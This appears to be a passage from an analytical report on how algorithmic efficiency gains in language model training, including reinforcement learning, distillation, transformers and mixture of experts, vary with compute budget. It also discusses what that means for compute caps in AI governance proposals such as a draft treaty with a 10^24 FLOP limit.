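In reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program checks whether they are right. Each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, they have the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

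DeepSeek used groups of 16. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is 81% for a model that succeeds one time in ten, 15% for one time in a hundred, and 1.6% for one time in a thousand. The weakest of these models would have to write about 1,000 answers for each useful group. Small models tend to succeed less often, so reinforcement learning on hard problems may waste compute below a certain model size.

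DeepSeek's early trials seem to support this. Reinforcement learning didn't meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The training worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

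But the same paper reports a success with a 7-billion-parameter model. After about 10,000 training steps, a version of Qwen2-Math-7B solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, while the ordinary fine-tuned version solved 7.9%. The base model already specialized in mathematics, so it probably found correct answers more often from the start. The minimum therefore seems to depend on the success rate rather than on size alone, and better pretraining data or easier problems could lower it.

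Khatri and colleagues describe an even smaller success, a 2025 project called ProRL. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours, and it rivaled larger models on some benchmarks. However, the training would cost about $48,000 at the roughly $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid for his GPT-2 reproduction. ProRL shows that a small model can benefit from reinforcement learning, but not that a developer with a small budget can afford enough of it.

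### Distillation against direct training

DeepSeek compared the two methods on two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The other learned only from the 805,000 examples.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
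| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation probably took less compute too. The reinforcement learning run produced about 5 million answers, while the distilled model trained on about 2 million examples, counting repeats. If the answers and examples were equally long, reinforcement learning took three to four times as much compute, partly because the model had to write the answers as well as learn from them. This estimate excludes the teacher's compute, as is usual. The ratio isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody knows how much more reinforcement learning the first copy would have needed to reach 72.6%, or whether it could have got there.

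The difference may come from what distillation and reinforcement learning can each teach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model by the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. When k is large, this measures which problems a model can solve at all. The distilled version did consistently better than the base model, while reinforcement learning remained limited by what the base model could already do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly interprets DeepSeek's results as showing that small models can imitate good reasoning but have trouble discovering it by trial and error. ProRL's developers reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model, which is evidence against a strict version of this view.

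A small developer can also distill a model first and then train it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models, but left this for others to test. A distilled student already solves many problems, so it would get a useful training signal much more often than its base model would.

### Slopes and ceilings

Khatri and colleagues studied how the choice of algorithm affects reinforcement learning as its budget grows. They trained mostly one 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The share of held-out problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

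R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the budget that gives half of the total improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Setting two such curves equal gives the gain function. If two algorithms differ only in C_mid, the gain is the ratio of their midpoints at every budget. If they differ in B, the gain grows or shrinks as a power of C, much as it does when two scaling exponents differ. If the new algorithm has a higher ceiling, the gain grows faster and faster, because the old algorithm needs ever more compute as it approaches its own ceiling.

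The next table illustrates this with two ceilings from the study, 0.52 and 0.61. Khatri and colleagues got the higher one by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. The other values are invented and the same for both algorithms: a starting pass rate of 0.20, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2.

| Old algorithm's budget | Old algorithm's pass rate | Gain from the higher ceiling |
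|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 0.36 | 1.3x |
| 8,000 GPU-hours | 0.50 | 2.4x |
| 32,000 GPU-hours | 0.52 | 8.6x |

Some changes helped only at larger budgets. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches both slowed learning at first but raised the performance ceiling. Other changes mainly made training more efficient. For example, generating answers continuously while the model trained raised the efficiency parameter B and had little effect on the ceiling. It reduced the time chips spent idle, so much of the saving was in time rather than FLOP.

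Once the researchers had combined the best choices, the ceiling also depended less on each one. Undoing a single change usually left the ceiling about the same. Going back to an older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which implies a gain that grows by only about 1.3x with each tenfold increase in budget.

Developers with small budgets may never get near the performance ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance usually plateaus far beyond the reach of compute-limited training. Before that, it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Extending this line predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used for the fit, though results in coding and planning varied more. A small developer should therefore care more about how quickly an algorithm improves a model than about where the improvement stops.

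These curves show how gains vary with the reinforcement learning budget for a fixed model. There is less evidence on model size, but it favors larger models. Khatri and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. As with distillation, this comparison leaves out earlier compute, in this case the extra compute needed to pretrain the larger model.

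### Does reasoning training favor scale?

Forethought argues that the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows strongly with scale, because small models succeed too rarely, don't learn a wide enough range of behaviors, and stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI's newsletter similarly suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a 10x efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests, but a single estimate can't show how the gain changes with the training budget.

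Forethought admits that the evidence isn't conclusive and that nobody has measured a clean gain function for reasoning training. Measuring one would be hard because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, and differences in any of them could affect the result. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which Forethought knows of no clear public measure. Gains may plausibly grow with scale, but ProRL and DeepSeek's success with a 7-billion-parameter model are good reasons not to assume a fixed minimum model size.

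Small models have improved quickly, and distillation may be the main reason. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 3x a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes proposes that most of this decline comes from distilling ever-better large models into small ones. His argument concerns the cost of running models, but a smaller model also takes less compute to train on the same amount of text.

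A commenter objected that distillation should give a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it. After that, small distilled models would improve only as fast as the large models they come from. Byrnes replied that a 50-billion-parameter student of a newer model should be better than one the same size trained from an older model. A 40-billion-parameter student of the newer model might then match a 100-billion-parameter student of the older one. The commenter accepted that distillation to a fixed size could work this way, but attributed the improvement largely to better data. If that data included reasoning written by the teacher model, the commenter thought the improvement might count as algorithmic progress instead.

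Byrnes and the commenter describe different gains. Inventing distillation helps once, while better teachers can keep lowering the compute a student needs. In Byrnes's example, the smaller student would need 2.5 times less compute to train on the same number of tokens, without any new method on the student's side. But the savings would continue only while someone kept producing better teachers, and the capacity gap suggests that a student of fixed size would eventually stop benefiting from them.

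## How fast a small budget has really gained

Nobody has measured how the gains from distillation and reasoning training change with the training budget. The table compares small and large runs for several other cases that have figures for both. It lists the old method's budget for the transformer and Chinchilla's split, and the new method's budget for mixture of experts.

| Innovation | Gain at a low budget | Gain at a high budget | As budgets grow | Range tested |
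|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 7.9x at 10^16 FLOP | 380x at 10^22 | Grows | Up to 2 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 1.1x at 10^18 | 2.2x to 3.4x at 10^22 | Grows above about 10^19 | Direct tests at 10^21 and about 5 × 10^23 |
| Dense to mixture of experts | 3.6x at 10^19 | 7.2x at 10^22 | Grows slowly | 10^18 to 6 × 10^20, plus one larger pair |
| Four component changes since 2017 | 1.33x at about 10^15 | Not measured | Roughly constant | Up to about 10^17 |
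| AdamW to Muon (in tokens) | Up to 1.4x at about 10^19 | 1.1x at about 10^21 | Shrinks, though Hyperball may prevent it | 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 2019 text to 2025 text | 12x at 10^19 | Not measured | Unclear, but strict filtering seems to lose value | 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Distillation | No gain function | No gain function | Seems to favor small students | 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters |
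| Reasoning training | No gain function | No gain function | Probably grows | Mostly one model of 8 billion parameters |

The transformer's gain grows much faster than any other, but it also relies on the longest extrapolation.

The gain from better text may hold up fairly well in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. In it, the developers of DCLM-Baseline claimed a 10x gain for their dataset, while most older datasets were within 3x of one another. The 10x and 12x gains come from different datasets and tests, so they don't establish a trend, but nothing here suggests that the gain has collapsed by 10^22 FLOP.

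Reconstructions of past progress probably favor inventions that help at large budgets. Researchers pick the changes that became important, and a change usually becomes important because the developers of large models keep it. Researchers would be unlikely to include a trick that saved half the compute at 10^17 FLOP and nothing at 10^22.

### Yearly rates at different budgets

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln(10)/ln(r) years. At the headline rate of 3x, it takes 2.1 years. The next table converts the other estimates.

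| Budget | Changes covered | Total gain | Yearly rate | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | Model and training methods, about a decade | 20x | 1.35x | 7.7 |
| 10^18 FLOP | Same, if dated 2012 to 2023 | 155x | 1.58x | 5.0 |
| 10^18 FLOP | Same, if dated 2017 to 2025 | 155x | 1.88x | 3.7 |
| 10^19 FLOP | Model recipes and text, 2019 to 2025 | 15x | 1.57x | 5.1 |
| Growing with the largest runs | Model and training methods, 2012 to 2023, current version | 3,360x | 2.1x | 3.1 |
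| Growing with the largest runs | Same, 2017 to 2025, first version | 21,400x | 3.5x | 1.8 |

Gundlach and colleagues give the 20x as a rough figure and compare it with a 32x improvement in hardware from Moore's law over ten years. A developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms. In the first version of their paper, they gave the same 20x for 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 155x that Forethought takes from that version for the same budget.

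The 20x also leaves out better text and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). At about this scale, Gundlach and colleagues multiply the 7.9x from the modern transformer by 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for text and 1.6x for tokenizers, which gives 76x, or about 1.5x a year from 2012 to 2023. Replacing their 3x for text with the 12x measured at 10^19 FLOP would raise the total to about 300x, or 1.55x a year up to 2025. This mixes gains in loss with gains in benchmark scores, and it assumes that the gains multiply, which they often don't.

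The two rates for the 155x gain differ only because they cover different periods. Forethought spreads the gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a halving time of about 13 months at 10^18 FLOP, compared with about 7 months for the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues study 2012 to 2023. Nearly all the inventions they count date from 2017 or later, so starting in 2012 adds five years with almost no progress.

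Most of the 155x comes from the transformer. The component changes and mixture of experts together contribute only about 2.7x in the reconstruction. Over eight years that is 1.13x a year, and a tenfold gain at that rate would take almost 19 years. Byrnes gives a higher estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His impression is that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have added perhaps another 10x on top of the transformer, or about 1.3x a year. On either estimate, someone who already had a transformer in 2018 and kept the same small budget has gained much more slowly since then than the 155x suggests, unless they also switched to better text.

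Other evidence suggests faster progress on modest capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall in training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss at 700x between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5x a year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. But this figure measures time, as does the closely matching 707x from Whitfill, a co-author of the paper. Counting operations instead gives only about 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

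The figure for image recognition is similar. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is a gain of 1.7x a year for a capability that never needed much compute. So efficiency at small budgets has improved more slowly than the headline rate, but still enough to matter over a decade.

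All of these estimates rely on published methods. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their model. Small developers can't use the methods that companies keep secret.

### What the same budget buys in later years

Another way to measure progress is to hold the budget fixed and see whether scores rise. In the appendix to their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues say they would need this evidence, at budgets of different sizes, to judge how much scale-dependence affects their estimate.

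The effect could be large. In their formula for capability, k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, new methods raise only b. If new methods also raised k by 10%, the efficiency gain would be proportional to F^0.09, making it about 3.5 times as large at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^18.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes close to the test that Ho and colleagues want. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks to estimate the highest score developers can typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This upper boundary was fitted to earlier models and then checked against later ones. It still held on four of the six benchmarks, with an error below 2% in the share of models expected to fall under it, but it kept rising on mathematical reasoning.

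If every budget had gained 3x a year, many later models should have exceeded the old boundary, except where scores were already near their maximum. So on most of these tasks, a developer with a fixed budget may have gained little. But the result pools models of very different sizes, so it doesn't show whether small budgets gained less than large ones.

### The choice of reference algorithm

The rates in the table also use different baselines. The 155x gain compares modern models with LSTMs, while the 15x gain at 10^19 FLOP starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. When gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline can affect the measured rate more than anything the developer does.

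Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year on an exponentially growing budget. Compared with LSTMs, the models' compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year. After four years it is seven times as large as at the start. Compared with dense transformers, the gain is 2x in the first year and 2x in every later year, so its growth rate is 0%. (The published fits for the LSTM and transformer would give 49% or 75% instead of 63%, depending on whose budget one uses.)

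Both rates are correct, and the developer has invented nothing in either case. The LSTM gets less competitive as budgets rise, so the same new model looks increasingly good by comparison. Above about 10^19 FLOP, comparison with a dense transformer that follows Kaplan's rule would also make the new model look better.

The 63% growth comes entirely from the growing budget, so if the developer's budget stayed at 10^18 FLOP, growth would be 0% whichever reference was used. Rapid improvement relative to LSTMs therefore gives a small developer no reason to expect next year's model to beat this year's at the same budget. Improving at a fixed budget would take a new method, better text or a better teacher.

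### Using one reference at every budget

A fairer comparison between budgets uses the same old and new methods at every budget. The next table compares the LSTM with a mixture-of-experts transformer over 2012 to 2023, using the fitted curves from the section on transformers. Each gain is the reduction in compute when the transformer matches the performance an LSTM could reach at the given budget.

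The middle columns use Gundlach and colleagues' assumption of a constant 2x gain from mixture of experts. The last two columns use the growing gain from Tian and colleagues' law, with about 3% of experts active.

| LSTM's budget | Total gain, constant 2x | Years for a tenfold fall | Total gain, growing | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 16x | 9.2 | 11x | 10.5 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 58x | 6.2 | 55x | 6.3 |
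| 10^20 FLOP | 208x | 4.7 | 270x | 4.5 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 760x | 3.8 | 1,300x | 3.5 |

Letting the mixture-of-experts gain grow makes little difference at the smallest budgets in the table and adds about 70% to the total at the largest. It doesn't add more because a dense transformer needs only about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP to do what took an LSTM 10^22, and at that lower budget mixture of experts saves about 3.5x rather than 7x. The first row is the least reliable, since its sparse model would use less than 10^15 FLOP, far below anything Tian and colleagues tested.

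The 58x gain at 10^18 FLOP is well below Forethought's 155x. Part of the difference comes from the later revision of the paper, and part may come from whether 10^18 FLOP is the old model's budget or the new model's. If it is the new model's, the same curves and a constant 2x give a gain of about 280x.

There is some reason to think the gain from mixture of experts grows. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's summary argues that studies will underestimate the gain unless they train each design on its own best amount of data. Gundlach and colleagues concede that some of the studies behind their 2x estimate did not do so.

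The law of Tian and colleagues implies that a sparse model's gain over a dense one grows with the training budget. If budgets grow 4.2x a year, that gain rises by about 16% a year instead of staying constant. Measured against LSTMs, the sparse model's gain would grow by nearly 90% a year instead of 63%, still without any new invention.

### Cheap and costly capabilities

The transformer and LSTM curves show how small training budgets can gain little even while the compute needed for more demanding capabilities falls sharply.

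Turning the two curves around gives the compute each network needs for a given reducible loss R. The ratio between them, which is the transformer's saving, is proportional to

R^(1/0.093 − 1/0.067) ≈ R^(−4.2)

The saving therefore grows about 18-fold each time the target reducible loss halves. For a loss of 5.3, the compute needed falls from 10^16 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^15, a saving of about 8x. For a loss of 2.9, which corresponds to higher capability, it falls from 10^24 FLOP to about 7 × 10^20, a saving of about 1,400x.

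A developer with 10^18 FLOP can't use most of that saving. This developer reaches a loss of 4.4 with an LSTM and 3.7 with a transformer, and an LSTM would have needed about 100 times the compute to reach 3.7. Reaching a loss of 2.9 now takes 1,400 times less compute than before, but still about 700 times this developer's budget. A developer with 10^21 FLOP can now reach it, although the old method would have needed a thousand times that budget. Developers save the most when their budgets are close to the new, lower compute requirement.

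A small developer gains little only by comparison, since a hundredfold saving is a lot. But they get that saving once, when they switch, while a developer whose budget keeps growing sees a larger multiplier every year.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. If the gap between the two scaling exponents were a quarter smaller, the compute needed for the more demanding capability would still fall by a larger factor than for the less demanding one. If the exponents were equal, as they nearly are for xLSTM and the transformer, the compute needed for both would fall by the same factor. For a method whose gain shrinks with compute, as Muon's seems to, the less demanding capability would benefit more.

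It also matters which method developers used when they first reached a capability with a large training budget. GPT-4 and its successors are transformers, so their training compute already reflects the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Reaching the same capabilities with less compute requires an improvement on the transformer recipe their developers used.

They do seem to have found such improvements. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median fall of 16x a year in the training compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had already reached, or tenfold in about ten months. Leading developers had long since switched to transformers by 2023, when that data starts, so the gains must have come from elsewhere, such as mixture of experts, better training text, distillation and other post-training.

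Some of the fall also comes from removing waste. The commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* who objected to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 suggested separating catch-up with such wasteful models from progress in the most efficient methods. That seems right, because a developer who already uses efficient methods can't expect to save 16x next year just because Grok 3's successors did.

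The distinction greatly affects how long a smaller developer has to wait. Suppose a new capability takes 10^25 FLOP and a developer has 10^21, so the compute required has to fall 10,000-fold. At 16x a year, this takes a little over three years. At 2.1x, it takes about 12 years, and at 1.57x about 20. The first part of the fall may well be fast, because the first developer to reach a capability rarely does so efficiently. But nobody has shown that the 16x rate continues down to a small budget, and any gain that works better in large runs will help less as the compute required falls.

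The central claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. When a new method steepens the scaling curve, it saves a larger share of the compute for capabilities that needed a lot of compute under the old method than for those that needed little. A developer with a small fixed budget therefore gets the smaller saving. Small developers may still have gained, and the claim doesn't cover better training text or distillation, which may have helped them more since 2019 than any change to the model.

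### Why 10^24 FLOP isn't small in this sense

A run of 10^24 FLOP is about 500 times smaller than the largest current run, if Mohri and colleagues' estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is right. But it is five million times larger than the largest transformer run in the LSTM comparison.

Extending the fitted curves gives a transformer gain of about 1,400x at an LSTM budget of 10^24 FLOP, compared with 29x at 10^18 and 7,800x at 5 × 10^26. These numbers are very uncertain, since nobody has trained an LSTM near those scales. Still, the gain at 10^24 FLOP is nearly 50 times the gain at 10^18, while the gain in the largest run is less than six times larger than at 10^24. The other gains that increase with budget have also grown substantially by 10^24 FLOP. For mixture of experts, the law of Tian and colleagues gives 12x, up from 2.9x at 10^18.

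DeepSeek-V3 was trained at roughly this scale. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, DeepSeek's run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used mixture of experts, a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI notes that its most useful innovations work best at scale. DeepSeek could still benefit from methods whose advantage grows with compute, even with less than a tenth of Llama's chip-hours. The slow rates measured at 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP are therefore a poor guide to what a developer with 10^24 FLOP can do.

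## What scale-dependence means for limits on training compute

Governments that want to restrict what AI models can do often restrict or flag training compute instead. A developer can estimate the compute before a run starts, while nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. But as algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute to reach. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today and a fifth of that in a few years, a developer could then reach it without crossing the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

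*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, describes two results of algorithmic efficiency gains. Regulators have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same capabilities, and developers can eventually reach those capabilities on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, limiting compute would no longer work.

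### The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written with this problem in mind. Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, want to postpone superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty.

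| What a developer wants to do | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Train a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only techniques on an official list |
| Train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
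| Keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (or the equivalent) together | Only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not easily exceed the cap.

The cap is a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly to leave room for algorithmic progress, and officials could lower it further. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

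The treaty would also ban research that makes training general-purpose AI much more efficient. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think the ban is necessary because they assume the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection.

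They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency that would come with little warning. Their example is the transformer, whose gain they put at 7.2x, or around two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues take a figure of 60x from the same 2024 study, so the jump may have been larger. Methods outside deep learning might need far less compute still.

The assumed 3x may be too low. Scher, who also did MIRI's catch-up analysis, judges that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 20x a year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to one chip in about eleven months.

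### The case for relying on a hard cap

Forethought argues that a cap would stay effective for longer than the 3x assumption implies. It says most past gains in pretraining efficiency grew with compute, and much of the measured progress therefore came from rising budgets. If future gains do too, capping budgets at 10^24 FLOP would also prevent some of the progress, and governments would have less need to ban research. In the hypothetical one-invention world, the cap would stay effective indefinitely.

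The same reasoning counts against the reverse policy, in which governments let training budgets grow but slow algorithmic progress. *AI 2040*, a plan of this kind, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought expects bigger budgets to make good methods easier to discover. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100x, rather than the 1,000x of a well-built one, and researchers would surely notice. Larger runs may also justify methods that nobody had a reason to try before.

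Arguing against a policy of letting training budgets rise takes less evidence than arguing for the cap. A single important method whose gain grows with compute could undermine that policy, whereas the cap works only if new methods bring few large gains at or below 10^24 FLOP.

### Weak points in the argument

Forethought's main comparison is at 10^18 FLOP, and the proposed cap is 10^24, a million times higher. Based on the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM would need about 106 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP, and about 23,000 times as much to match one trained with 10^24. If governments had capped training at 10^24 FLOP in 2016, developers could still have achieved the full 23,000-fold gain by switching to transformers.

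The 23,000x figure is a very long extrapolation, but Forethought relies on the same experiments. Forethought notes that the rate of progress would differ at other amounts of compute. It doesn't calculate the rate at 10^24 FLOP, which is the one that matters for the treaty.

A cap would still stop the transformer's gain from growing further. Progress below 10^24 FLOP would then depend on new methods, better data and post-training, which may or may not help large runs more than small ones. xLSTM, a newer network, seems to scale about as well as the transformer, so a cap would not remove its advantage.

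*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that known improvements that work at any scale, such as rotary encoding, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x in small models. It concludes that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't prevent all of it. But 3.5x is only about a year of progress at the headline rate, and the experiment doesn't show how often researchers will find more such improvements.

A cap could also change which methods researchers look for. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, suggests that scarce compute might push them toward methods that suit smaller runs. Past methods may have favored large runs partly because developers chose them expecting their budgets to grow.

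Data and distillation are a more immediate problem. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers have published many of them for anyone to download. The treaty's stricter limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving these models much, but many useful changes would fit under it. Distillation would probably yield smaller gains over time, because developers under the cap couldn't keep using more compute to train stronger teachers.

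Some capabilities already take so little compute that the rate of progress hardly matters. AlphaFold, though harmless, shows how much a specialized model can do with 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the treaty's monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues say that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. They prefer a low cap because, they say, nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take.

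### Finding new methods with limited compute

Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute would make it harder to use good methods and also to discover them, because researchers may abandon a method that shows only a modest gain in a small trial. If most gains grow with compute, they expect regulation or a shortage of chips to slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Small trials can also make a method look too good. Epoch AI's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer who can't run large trials would therefore waste effort on some bad ideas and miss some good ones.

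Even so, researchers have developed many important methods with little compute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. The table shows four of these innovations, with his hardware figures converted to H100s.

| Innovation | Compute for the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
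|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 |
| ZeRO (a way to spread training over many chips) | Negligible | 51 |

Either a cap of 8 H100s or a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers had to test them on the right hardware but didn't need to train whole models.

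The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and researchers could have developed at least half of these innovations on clusters that small. All the experiments in the transformer paper used less than 0.5% of 10^22 FLOP, so small runs were enough to reveal the benefit of the transformer, the most important known method whose gain grows with compute.

Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and earlier research, as well as most of the later work showing that a method still helped in large models. Gundlach and colleagues expect a cap to obstruct that later work. Barnett's list also covers only pretraining methods that developers made public.

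Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the compute used has grown about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap on training compute near that level might slow research. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to economize, so they may need less than the trend suggests.

Even without the treaty's research ban, its list of approved techniques might hinder discovery more than its 10^24 FLOP cap would. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only listed techniques, so researchers could test new ones only below that level. They might miss a method that starts to help only between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Missing a method that helps only above 10^24 FLOP would not matter to anyone who obeyed the cap.

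### Wider access and a moving frontier

A threshold can also be useful without keeping a capability out of everyone's reach. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which existing capabilities get cheaper, and a performance effect, in which the best models keep improving. The two occur together. Better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to only $5 in 2021. Large developers can use the same improvements to train more capable models, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

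Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Governments could require these developers to test their models and share the results, and could then prepare defenses before a capability spreads. This delay matters most where attack is easier than defense, as it may be in biotechnology.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 suit this purpose reasonably well. They need to cover the developers likely to reach a new capability, but not every developer who can match an old one. Efficiency gains that grow with compute help, because they widen the largest developers' lead. A hard cap is more difficult to make effective, because it fails as soon as one developer can reach the dangerous capability with less compute than the cap allows.

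*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers eventually catch up even if algorithmic gains grow with compute, provided that some algorithmic progress remains available to the whole field. It accepts that secrecy could slow this down considerably. Catching up could easily take longer than the few years for which a government has to choose a compute threshold.

Under a cap, the largest developers could no longer extend their lead by using more compute. But the performance effect would continue, with each new method that works at 10^24 FLOP raising the capability of the best model anyone could legally train.

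### How long the cap would hold

If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, a developer could reach it under a cap of 10^24 once the requirement had fallen tenfold. The table uses three rates: the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured in small models, the headline 3x, and Anson Ho's best guess of 10x in Epoch AI's newsletter. The last row starts from the estimated size of the largest current run.

| Compute needed today | Years at 1.57x | Years at 3x | Years at 10x |
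|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 13.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves. After five years, the cap would be about 10^23 FLOP if efficiency improves 1.57x a year, 4 × 10^21 at 3x, and 10^19 at 10x. At 3x, the cap would be below the level at which the draft treaty now requires monitoring. At 10x, it would prohibit any training run larger than the largest ones in Patel and Han's experiment.

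The 1.57x figure probably doesn't apply to this cap of 10^24 FLOP, because Patel and Han stopped at 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that budget, and some methods save more compute at the higher budget. The first tenfold fall in the compute needed to reach the capability could also come quickly if the first developer to reach it used more than necessary.

However, all three rates come from years when researchers were free to publish and most large developers' budgets were growing. A cap would end the growth in budgets, and a research ban would make new methods rarer. If research continued freely, one to five years would be a reasonable range for the 10^25 FLOP capability, though the cap could hold longer if Forethought is right about future methods.

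### AI research on a fixed stock of compute

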